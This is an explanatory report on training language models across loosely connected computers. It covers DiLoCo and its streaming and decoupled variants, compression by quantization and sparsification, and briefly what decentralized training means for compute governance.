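# Distributed training over loosely connected computers: methods, open-source projects and the governance of compute

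## Why training normally needs chips that sit close together

Distributed training means training a single AI model on machines in different places that exchange data over slow links. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, ordinarily train them in one data center, where thousands of GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel) work in step over very fast connections. In recent years researchers have found ways to reduce the need for such fast connections, and several groups have trained models over ordinary internet lines.

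Large companies are interested in these methods because a single site may not have enough electricity. Smaller groups hope to pool chips that they could never afford to put in one place. For both, the obstacle is that in standard training the chips merge their results after every step, each time exchanging an amount of data about as large as the model.

### One training step

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that function, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training starts from random parameters and improves them in small steps. At each step the training software takes a batch of text from the training data. The model predicts each token in the batch from the tokens before it (the forward pass), and the software computes a score, the loss, for how far off the predictions were. A second calculation,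 the backward pass, works out for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter. In the update, an algorithm called the optimizer then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step.

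DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, illustrates the scale of training. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches that grew to 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each. At about 63 million tokens per batch, that makes some 235,000 updates. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips completed them in less than two months, or roughly one every twenty seconds.

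Researchers count the total arithmetic of a training run, its training compute, in FLOP: single operations on decimal numbers. The forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass costs about twice as much. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the training compute of INTELLECT-1 at 6 × 10²² FLOP on this basis. The startup Prime Intellect trained that 10-billion-parameter model over the internet on 1 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so only those count in the calculation, and the total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

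The location of the chips does not enter into the formula. Distance shows up elsewhere, in the time that chips spend waiting for data.

### Sharing a batch among replicas

A single chip would have needed about 300 years for DeepSeek's run, so developers have to divide the work. The simplest way is data parallelism. Several replicas, each a complete copy of the model on its own chip or group of chips, start from identical parameters. Each replica processes a different part of the batch and computes a gradient from that part alone. The replicas then exchange their gradients and take the average:

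gradient for the update = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R

where R is the number of replicas. Every replica applies the same update, so all of them hold identical parameters again when the next step begins. If the shares are equal, the average is the gradient that one enormous machine would have computed from the whole batch. Apart from rounding, data parallelism speeds up training and leaves the resulting model unchanged.

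The replicas must average their gradients at each step, and none can start the next step until the averaging is complete. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) illustrates the resulting delay with round numbers. If the chips need 4 seconds to process a batch and 1 second to synchronize, they lose a fifth of their time. If synchronization over the public internet takes 60 seconds, they compute for only 4 of every 64 seconds, and utilization falls to 6.25%. Sixty seconds is an optimistic assumption for a large model, as shown below.

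Data parallelism also needs the fewest exchanges. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* compares it with other ways to divide the work. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different chips, which must pass on intermediate results at every boundary. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips, which must then exchange data after every one or two multiplications. Large training runs usually combine several of these methods, so some of their traffic is far more frequent than once per step.

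### Bandwidth and latency

How long an exchange takes depends on the link's bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second, and latency is the delay before any data starts to arrive, regardless of how much is sent. A company can increase bandwidth by laying more fiber, but distance sets a minimum latency because a signal in ordinary glass fiber travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts this minimum at 5 microseconds per kilometer, or 24 milliseconds for a network 4,800 km long.

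Data centers have far more bandwidth than homes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes DeepSeek's cluster, in which each server has eight network cards of 400 gigabits per second. Links between the chips inside a server are faster still. Epoch AI assumes that a typical home connection uploads at 60 megabits per second. That is close to the median of 68 megabits for fixed lines in the United States in early 2026, as reported in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a summary of speed tests by the firm of that name. One of DeepSeek's network cards can carry about 6,000 times as much data per second as the median US line can upload. Upload speed is the tighter limit because contributors have to send gradients as well as receive them, and the median US download is more than four times as fast.

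Engineers change their designs for much smaller differences in link speed than this. DeepSeek trained on the H800, a version of NVIDIA's H100 chip whose links within the server were slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with regulations. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism during training because of this reduction.

Whether bandwidth or latency is the bottleneck depends on how the work is divided. Data parallelism produces one huge message per step, and a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters if the message takes hours to send. Tensor parallelism, which splits single multiplications between chips, produces many small messages, so the delays add up. In a simple model of such a run, Epoch AI counts four exchanges per layer for each update, or 480 for 120 layers. At 9 microseconds each, the figure Epoch uses for a cluster, the delays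 total about 4 milliseconds per update. At 100 milliseconds each, a plausible delay on an internet connection, they total 48 seconds, even with unlimited bandwidth. Chips that use tensor parallelism therefore have to sit side by side. It is less clear that whole replicas of the model must be close together, and for them the main problem is bandwidth.

### A large model over home connections

To show how large that problem is, Epoch AI worked out how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 by plain data parallelism between homes. The calculation has four steps:

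- 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million make about 235,000 updates.
- A gradient with 671 billion entries of 32 bits each comes to about 21.5 trillion bits. Each replica sends that amount and receives it back, so an update moves about 43 trillion bits over the line.
- At 60 megabits per second, this takes about 716,000 seconds, or 8 days.
- 235,000 updates of 8 days each take about 5,000 years.

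A single 400-gigabit card would move the same data in under two minutes, and DeepSeek had one for each of its 2,048 chips.

Some of the assumptions are too pessimistic. Home downloads are faster than 60 megabits per second, and at median US upload and download speeds an update would take about four and a half days and the whole run about 2,800 years. Using 16-bit numbers would halve those times. Other assumptions are too optimistic. The estimate leaves out computing time and assumes that every contributor can hold a complete replica, whose parameters alone fill 2.7 terabytes at 32-bit precision, far more than any home graphics card can hold.

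Adding contributors does not relieve this bottleneck, because each replica processes a smaller part of the batch but still has to send and receive a gradient for the entire model. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates, but beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, a larger batch barely improves the gradient and the extra computation is wasted. Even if a batch ten times as large worked perfectly, the run would still take 500 years.

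By the same arithmetic, Epoch AI finds that home connections could support a model of at most about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3, if each exchange may take no more than ten minutes. Even a business line with 10 gigabits per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds would limit a model to about 560 million parameters if each exchange had to finish within a second, according to Epoch AI's analysis of long-distance training.

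All of this applies to plain data parallelism, with a full exchange after every step. In general form, the communication time is

time ≈ number of exchanges × 2 × parameters × bits per parameter / bandwidth

and each term in the numerator is open to attack. DiLoCo, for example, lets replicas train alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges. Other methods send fewer bits, or give each contributor only a part of the model. Since the shortfall is a factor of many thousands, a modest saving on any one term would be of little use.

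### Who owns the machines

Distributed training comes in three arrangements, which differ in who supplies the computers and who may join.

In multi-site training, one organization spreads a run over several data centers that it owns or rents. Google split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model among nearby data center buildings, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA has tested the approach on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two sites 1,000 km apart. Companies like these can lay their own fiber instead of relying on the public internet. Epoch's design for a very large run across 23 sites assumes links of 6 petabits per second, a hundred million times the speed of a home upload. Links that fast make it practical for sites to exchange data even after every training step.

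Decentralized training uses machines that many parties contribute and connect over the ordinary internet. In a whitelisted run, the organizers approve the contributors beforehand. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1 was such a run, with up to 14 groups of machines and 112 H100 chips in total.

A permissionless run is open to anyone who meets the technical requirements, which can be demanding. Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model in a permissionless run and expected each peer (one contributor's machine or group of machines) to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which are data center equipment. The company Pluralis Research required much less for the run it describes in *Agora* (2026), in which 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, joined and left over 40 days to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters.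 Organizers of permissionless runs cannot assume that strangers are competent or honest, a problem that whitelisted runs largely avoid.

Authors disagree on what to call these arrangements. Historically, "distributed training" meant training on more than one GPU, which now describes every large model. Kryś and colleagues therefore propose reserving "distributed" for runs that a central entity coordinates across distant data centers, and "decentralized" for runs on community machines without a central coordinator. But Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for the multi-site runs of a single company, as does the news outlet Transformer in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Lidin and colleagues apply both words to their own run.

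The proposal also has a weakness. Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol is fully decentralized yet, and the organizers of INTELLECT-1, their example of decentralized training, decided who could take part. Ownership of the machines separates the terms more clearly than coordination does. Multi-site training uses one organization's machines, decentralized training uses those of many organizations, and distributed training covers both.

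Compute governance is policy that acts on AI through the chips and data centers it needs. One example is a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which legal duties apply. The location of the chips matters because, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues, thousands of chips in one power-hungry data center are easy to detect, while a government that wants to inspect or stop a training run on scattered machines has no single building to go to.

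## Training separately and combining the results rarely

In plain data parallelism, replicas exchange gradients after every training step. Letting each replica train alone for a while and merging the copies only occasionally reduces this traffic, but the merged model can get worse if the replicas train separately for too long or if there are too many of them.

### Local SGD

The simplest scheme of this kind is local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic update rule from the previous section, applied to randomly chosen batches. Each replica runs SGD on its own data for H steps. The replicas then average their parameters, and each continues training from that average.

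With H = 1, this is ordinary data parallelism, because averaging replicas that start from the same point and take one step each gives the same result as taking one step with the averaged gradient. With a larger H, the replicas compute their second and later gradients at different points, so the equivalence no longer holds.

Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that for convex problems this scheme, local SGD, converges at the same rate as standard training for the same number of computed gradients. It can also reduce the number of exchanges by a factor of up to √T, where T is the number of steps. For a run of 235,000 updates, like DeepSeek-V3's, √T is about 485.

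A convex problem has a loss shaped like a single bowl, so the average of two sets of parameters is never worse than the worse of the two. This guarantee does not hold for language models, and early results with large neural networks were discouraging. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) recounts a 2021 study of image recognition, which found that local SGD lost quality with 16 or more replicas and concluded that it "encounters challenges at scale".

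### DiLoCo step by step

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, comes from Google DeepMind. It keeps the rhythm of local SGD but uses a better optimizer inside each replica and replaces the plain averaging with an optimizer of its own. One round has five steps:

1. Every replica starts from the same parameters θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which adapts the step length for each parameter. Replica i ends up with parameters θᵢ.
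3. Each replica computes its pseudo-gradient, the difference between where it started and where it ended: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ
4. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R
5. An outer step updates the shared parameters with Nesterov momentum: m ← μm + Δ, then θ ← θ − η(Δ + μm)

All replicas copy the new θ, and the next round begins. In the outer step, η is the outer learning rate and m is the momentum, a running total of past pseudo-gradients that gives less weight to older ones. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the outer step reduces to plain averaging. Douillard and colleagues compared this with several other rules and found that Nesterov momentum with η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9 worked best.

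To see what momentum does, suppose a model has a single parameter, whose value is 10. After the first H inner steps, replica A has moved it to 9.0 and replica B to 9.6. Their pseudo-gradients are 1.0 and 0.4, which average 0.7, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 9.3. In DiLoCo, the momentum starts at zero and becomes 0.7. The outer step is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.931, so the parameter becomes 9.069.

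Both replicas start the second round from 9.069. If they lower the parameter by 0.4 and 0.2, the average pseudo-gradient is 0.3 and the momentum grows to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.93. The outer step is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 0.93), or about 0.80. This is more than twice the replicas' average change, because both rounds moved the parameter in the same direction.

A pseudo-gradient has one entry per parameter, like a gradient, so each exchange is as large as before. The saving comes entirely from making fewer exchanges. At H = 500, the 5,000 years of home-connection traffic calculated above for DeepSeek-V3 shrink to about ten, which is still far too long. DiLoCo also needs more memory than data parallelism because it also stores the shared parameters and the outer momentum. The later Streaming DiLoCo paper puts the increase in storage for parameters and optimizer data at two-thirds.

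### The first experiments

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of 60 to 400 million parameters, trained on C4, a collection of web text. In the main experiment, they trained a 150-million-parameter model conventionally for 24,000 steps, then trained eight replicas of it for 128 rounds of 500 steps each. They measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

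| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Compute | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | none | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times as large | 8× | 1× | every step | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 8× | 1× | every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many updates | 8× | 8× | none | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than data parallelism with the same compute and one five-hundredth of the exchanges. As the last row shows, spending that compute on one replica that made eight times as many updates in sequence produced an even better model but took eight times as long. Douillard and colleagues attribute the difference in quality to DiLoCo's outer updates, which in effect use too large a batch.

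The method still worked well when communication was disrupted or infrequent. Perplexity rose by only 2.1% when each replica missed half of its exchanges at random, even though each was training on a different kind of text. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised it by 2.9%. Adding replicas brought diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 64 lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, although it took eight times as much compute because each replica processed as much data as before.

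Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with open-source code. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a 150-million-parameter model from scratch with eight replicas and reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for data parallelism with the same compute. This confirms DeepMind's main result, but the OpenDiLoCo run matched data parallelism only at the end, after 88,000 steps, whereas DeepMind's had done so by about step 64,000. Halfway through, the eight-replica model was clearly worse than a data-parallel one, and four replicas would have been more efficient.

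Jaghouar and colleagues also trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using four replicas. Data parallelism reached a perplexity of 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 with exchanges every 125 steps and 11.14 with exchanges every 500. They suspect that 500 steps were too many because the batches were four times as large, so each replica processed four times as much text between exchanges. If so, H = 500 does not suit every training run, and part of the reported saving in communication depends on batch size.

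The test over real connections used four replicas in Canada, Finland and two US states, each on eight H100 chips. The links carried between 127 and 935 megabits per second. The replicas trained alone for about 67.5 minutes, then spent 300 seconds, or 6.9% of the total time, exchanging results.

### What additional replicas cost

Replicas that train separately see different text, and the longer they go without an exchange, the further apart their parameters drift. If replica A in the example had raised its parameter by 0.5 and replica B had lowered it by 0.5, the average pseudo-gradient would have been zero, and both replicas' H steps of computation on that parameter would have been wasted. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) finds a related effect in a simplified mathematical model of DiLoCo, where several replicas produce noisier updates than one at the same total batch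 size.

Google researchers have made the most thorough measurement of how combining results rarely affects a model's loss. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with data parallelism and with DiLoCo. The DiLoCo runs used one, two, four or eight replicas, with exchanges every 30 steps. They trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, split each batch among the replicas and tuned the learning rates and batch size for each case. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with settings extrapolated from the smaller ones. The percentages below show how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below data parallelism's.

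| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The loss rises with the number of replicas at nearly every model size, but the increase is smaller for larger models. With two replicas, DiLoCo beats data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters and above. Part of that advantage comes from DiLoCo's outer step, an occasional momentum step that improves the optimizer even without distributed training. A single replica with this step also beats data parallelism, though it saves no communication.

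Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. This holds throughout their tuned runs but is less clear for their two largest models, whose settings were predicted. With four replicas, the gap between the two methods was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, about 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. These increases are tiny, so the gap may have levelled off, or the predicted settings may have been slightly wrong.

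DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches than data parallelism, so more chips can work at once. Larger models lost less quality than smaller ones when replicas exchanged results less often, up to the longest interval tested, 300 steps. Charles and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth replicas of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 need to spend half their time computing. Data parallelism needs 324 gigabits per second, and DiLoCo with H = 300 needs 1.7. The DiLoCo figure is about 25 times the upload speed of the median US home line, though a business line can provide it.

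### From 8 replicas to 10,000

A project that pools home computers might want thousands of replicas. Epoch AI used the study by Charles and colleagues to estimate what that would cost. On its reading, going from one replica to eight does as much damage as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same factor again, the arithmetic is:

- The number of eightfold increases between 1 and 10,000 is log 10,000 / log 8 ≈ 4.43.
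- The total cost is 1.5 to the power of 4.43, or about 6.

A decentralized run with 10,000 replicas would therefore need about six times as much compute as a centralized run to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls its estimate naive.

The factor of 1.5 is reasonable for eight replicas. One of the formulas that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results is

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × R^(0.0116)

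where N is the number of parameters and R the number of replicas. Eight replicas raise the loss by 8^0.0116, or 2.4%. To bring it down again, the model has to be about 28% larger, and since the training text grows in proportion, compute rises by 1.28², or roughly 1.6 times.

The extrapolation is much less certain. Small changes in the starting figure grow when it is raised to a power of 4.43. For 10,000 replicas, the formula above gives about 9 instead of 6, while the measured losses at 2.4 billion parameters, where eight replicas do less damage, give just under 4. The choice of formula matters even more. Charles and colleagues tried four, and the one that best predicted the held-out results has R in the exponent, so the penalty grows exponentially and becomes absurdly large long before 10,000 replicas. They leave open which formula is right, and it can't be determined from data that end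 at eight replicas.

Batch size also limits the number of replicas that are practical. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches held 15,360 sequences, so 10,000 replicas would get one or two sequences each per step. Larger batches would help up to a point, but no one in these studies trained at close to that scale.

Tests with more replicas suggest that the naive figure is too low, at least for small models. *LACCO* (2026) reports DiLoCo runs with a 134-million-parameter model, a fixed total batch size and exchanges every 30 steps. The loss was 2.941 with two replicas, 3.029 with eight and 3.143 with sixteen. From two to sixteen replicas, the loss rose by 6.9%, while the formula above predicts 2.4%. Some of the excess may be due to tuning, because the other settings stayed the same as the number of replicas changed.

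*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) covers runs with up to 128 replicas. With 128 replicas and a model of 178 million parameters, DiLoCo's loss was 16.5% higher than that of data parallelism, while the formula implies about 6%. Under the scaling law that Charles and colleagues give for data parallelism, a loss 16.5% higher corresponds to training with about 25 times less compute. This conversion is crude because the two studies used different set-ups, but the result is already well above Epoch AI's sixfold estimate, which is for many more replicas.

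In the same study, IsoLoCo, a variant that borrows its averaging rule from research on merging separately trained models, reduced the gap at 128 replicas to 9.7%, which by the same conversion is equivalent to training with roughly 7 times less compute. Larger models should also have a smaller penalty if the trend found at Google continues. The penalty is small and well measured for a handful of replicas but unknown for thousands, so an organizer would do well to group machines into fewer, larger replicas where the connections allow it.

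### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo also loses time to communication. All replicas send their complete pseudo-gradients at the same moment, and their chips are idle until the transfer finishes. The network connection is unused for most of each round and overloaded at the end.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, deal with both problems. They divide the model into fragments of a few layers each, and the replicas synchronize one fragment at a time. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the replicas exchange the first fragment after steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second after steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, and the total data exchanged stays the same, but the peaks are lower. For a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, the peak falls by a factor of eight.

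The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the result arrives, a few steps later, the local copy has moved on. Each replica then mixes the two:

new fragment = α × local version + (1 − α) × synchronized version

α is the weight a replica gives its own version of a fragment when it merges in the shared one. With α = 0 it discards the steps it took on that fragment while waiting, with α = 1 it uses nothing from the other replicas, and with α = 0.5 it averages the two versions. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, but Douillard and colleagues advise against delays of more than five steps because they save little additional time.

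The third change is to send each number in only four bits, a compression method that the next section explains. With all three changes, exchanges every 100 steps and two replicas, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. Its loss was 2.45, the same as with data parallelism. It scored slightly better on two question-answering benchmarks and about two points worse on a third. Total traffic fell from 4,418 terabytes to 11. They estimate that the run would take 8.75 hours instead of 1,097 over a link of 1 gigabit per second, and 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth.

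The paper calls this a step "towards a distributed free lunch", but its main tests used only two replicas, a number at which Charles and colleagues found almost no penalty to begin with. The gain from overlapping also depends on how slow the connection is. In the three-country run by Jaghouar and colleagues, an inner step took about 8 seconds and an exchange took 300, so five steps of overlap would hide only 40 of those seconds. If the model were split into eight fragments, each exchange would take about 37 seconds and just fit within the overlap, but it would not fit with a larger model on a home connection.

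Fragments seem to matter for stability too. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap without fragments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training broke down after about 900 steps with a delay of five steps, and after about 500 with the settings recommended in the Streaming paper. A late update apparently disrupts training more when it covers the whole model than when it covers a few layers at a time. *LACCO* overlaps training and communication in another way, and its loss stayed within 1% of ordinary DiLoCo's with up to 16 replicas. Eager DiLoCo, an older overlapping method, did much worse at 16 replicas, with a loss of 3.445 against 3.154.

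### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all replicas to advance in step, so if one crashes or falls behind, the others have to wait. This is a problem even for a company with excellent network connections, because in a cluster of a million chips some chip is always failing.

In April 2026 Google published a version without this requirement. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents it as a way to train language models across distant data centers with less bandwidth and more tolerance for hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team from Google DeepMind and Google Research, gives the technical details.

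The system has two kinds of components. Learners are groups of chips that each train one replica. They never wait for one another. The syncer is a central program, running on ordinary processors, that holds the shared parameters and carries out the outer steps. As in Streaming DiLoCo, it handles one fragment at a time. The tests used 24 fragments and synchronized each of them every 24 steps, so that one fragment was due at every step. An update proceeds as follows:

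1. After every inner step, each learner reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update of each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. This number is the quorum, and in most tests it was one.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer for stragglers. This is the grace window.
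4. The syncer collects the fragment from all learners that have reported, and averages their changes. Learners that have processed more tokens count for more.
5. It takes an outer step and sends the new fragment back. The learners, which have been training all along, overwrite their old version with it.

The length of the grace window depends on how much slack the schedule leaves. In the tests, an update had to be complete within two inner steps, so

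slack = 2 × time per step − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

If a step takes 10 seconds, the quorum is complete after 3, and the synchronization takes 9, the slack is 8 seconds. The syncer can use most of that to wait for more learners without delaying the others.

The averaging in step 4 also differs from the original method. When learners disagree, their pseudo-gradients partly cancel, so their average is shorter than the individual pseudo-gradients. The syncer therefore averages their lengths and directions separately. According to the paper, this improves results as the number of learners grows.

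#### Training through failures

In the main test, the team trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using eight learners. They simulated the failures that might occur in a cluster of 1.2 million chips if each chip failed once a year on average, which means one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. They compared the results with "elastic" data parallelism, which has to stop the whole cluster briefly after a failure to reorganize, then continues without the affected group of chips.

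| | Useful time | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic data parallelism, no failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Elastic data parallelism, with failures | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, no failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, with failures | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

Useful time is the share of the cluster's capacity that goes into training steps. Decoupled DiLoCo had far more of it than elastic data parallelism because a failure interrupts only one learner, an eighth of the cluster, while the other seven continue. The two methods' benchmark averages were within about a point of each other. Without elasticity, data parallelism would have had only 27% useful time.

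For the mixed-hardware test, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens, with four learners on one type of Google TPU and four on another. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added further random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, useful time was 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, useful time rose to 100%, but the average on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because most updates contained the work of a single learner. Adding the grace window brought that average back to 37.0, and useful time stayed at 100%. The average on text benchmarks was 54.4 when the syncer waited for all learners, 51.4 with a quorum of one and no grace window, and 55.3 with the grace window added.

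A further test added learners temporarily, to simulate spare chips becoming available at night. Doubling the number of learners for half of the computation cut training time by 25%. Data parallelism gained nothing from the extra learners, because reorganizing and slower exchanges cancelled out the time saved.

These results apply more to large companies than to volunteers. The failures were simulated, and the physical runs used thousands of chips rather than a million. The assumed failure rate, which the paper calls aggressive, makes the advantage over data parallelism larger than it would be in a smaller or more reliable cluster. At 150,000 chips, useful time is 98%, compared with 88% for data parallelism. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of current commercial models. All the chips were Google's and ran under its own scheduling software. Most tests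 used eight learners, so they reveal little about the drawbacks of using hundreds.

A learner that returns after a failure contributes work based on outdated parameters, and *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) points out that neither Decoupled DiLoCo nor its relatives explicitly account for how outdated an update is. That may hardly matter with eight similar learners in one company's data centers. It could matter more with home computers, which differ far more in speed and some of which would return after hours or days.

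## Making each update smaller

With DiLoCo, computers exchange updates less often, but each update still contains one number for every parameter. At 32 bits per number, an update for a model the size of Covenant-72B is 291 gigabytes, which would take almost six hours to send at 110 megabits per second. Developers can shrink the update by storing each number in fewer bits (quantization) or by leaving out most of the numbers (sparsification). Both methods lose information, but error feedback recovers part of it in later rounds.

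### Fewer bits per number

Quantization sorts numbers into a small set of buckets and sends only the bucket's label. With 8 bits per label, there can be 256 buckets. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe how Prime Intellect did this for each tensor, or block of parameters, in its 10-billion-parameter model:

1. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the pseudo-gradient's entries in the tensor.
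2. Divide the range from μ − 6σ to μ + 6σ into 256 equal buckets.
3. Send each entry as the number of its bucket.
4. On arrival, replace each bucket number with the average of the entries that fell into that bucket.

If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.001, each bucket is about 0.00005 wide, so an entry within the range is off by less than that after transmission. Adding numbers in 8-bit form would introduce further errors, so the software converts them back to 32 bits before adding them.

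Sending each number in an update as 8 bits instead of 32 makes the message four times smaller. INTELLECT-1's replicas also trained for 100 steps between exchanges, so the total traffic was 400 times lower than with 32-bit data parallelism.

Jaghouar and colleagues argue that rounding pseudo-gradients does less harm than rounding parameters, because a pseudo-gradient contains only the changes since the last exchange. Later experiments suggest that 8 bits per value is more than necessary. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined quantization with the two techniques described next on a 512-million-parameter model. The final loss was 2.70 with both 2 and 32 bits per value. With 1 bit it was 4.79, which means that training had failed.

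The compression ratio is the size of the full update divided by the size of what a peer sends. Using 2 bits per number instead of 32 gives a ratio of 16. To compress the update much further, peers have to leave some numbers out.

### Sending only the largest entries

The usual form of sparsification is Top-k, in which a peer sends the k entries with the largest absolute values and the receivers treat all others as zero. When Sarfi and colleagues sent 3.12% of the entries, the loss was 2.70 with the largest entries and 2.98 with randomly chosen ones.

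The receivers also need to know where each value belongs. In a list of 72.7 billion entries, a position takes 37 bits, more than the uncompressed value itself. Sarfi and colleagues therefore cut every tensor into chunks of 4,096 entries and pick the largest in each. A position inside a chunk takes only 12 bits, since 2¹² = 4,096.

On its own, Top-k would ignore any parameter that changes slowly but steadily, because its entry would never be among the largest. Error feedback solves this by having each peer buffer what it did not send and add it to its next pseudo-gradient.

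Suppose a model has four parameters and each peer sends only its largest entry each round. In the first round, a peer's pseudo-gradient is (0.9, 0.4, −0.1, 0.3). It sends the 0.9 and keeps the rest, (0, 0.4, −0.1, 0.3), in a buffer. Before the next round, the peer shrinks the buffered values by 5% so that leftovers gradually fade. If the second pseudo-gradient is (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2), adding it to the buffer gives (0.2, 0.68, 0.005, 0.085). The peer now sends 0.68 for the second parameter, which covers nearly all of that parameter's change over both rounds. Without the buffer, it would have sent 0.3, and the earlier 0.4 would have been lost.

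### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, combines these techniques with DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges. After H inner steps, peer i carries out three calculations:

1. Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ
2. sᵢ = Q(Top-k(βeᵢ + Δᵢ))
3. eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ − sᵢ

The first gives the pseudo-gradient, as in DiLoCo. The second gives the message sᵢ. The peer adds the faded buffer βeᵢ to the pseudo-gradient, picks the k largest entries in each chunk and quantizes them (Q). In the third, everything the message left out goes into the buffer, including the rounding errors from quantization. The peers then average their messages and subtract the result from the shared parameters:

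θ ← θ − η(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_R) / R

Lidin and colleagues used β = 0.95 for Covenant-72B. They kept η at 1 until progress began to level off late in the run, then lowered it to 0.65.

This outer step has no momentum, although momentum made DiLoCo better than plain averaging. Sarfi and colleagues first added Top-k to DiLoCo and kept its momentum, but this did badly when peers sent few entries. They suspect the momentum kept repeating the few large entries it had received until these dominated later updates.

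The buffer seems to serve the same purpose as momentum, since it also accumulates past pseudo-gradients. Sarfi and colleagues tested this idea on DiLoCo without compressing anything. The loss was 2.760 with DiLoCo's usual momentum and 2.868 without momentum. They then gave each replica its own momentum and deleted the largest 25% of its entries after every round, much as error feedback removes from the buffer whatever a peer has sent. The loss was 2.761, so the smaller entries that remained were enough to preserve the benefit of momentum.

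This also explains why sending more entries improves SparseLoCo only up to a point, after which the loss rises again. A peer that sends nearly everything has a nearly empty buffer, so the method turns into DiLoCo without momentum.

### DeMo

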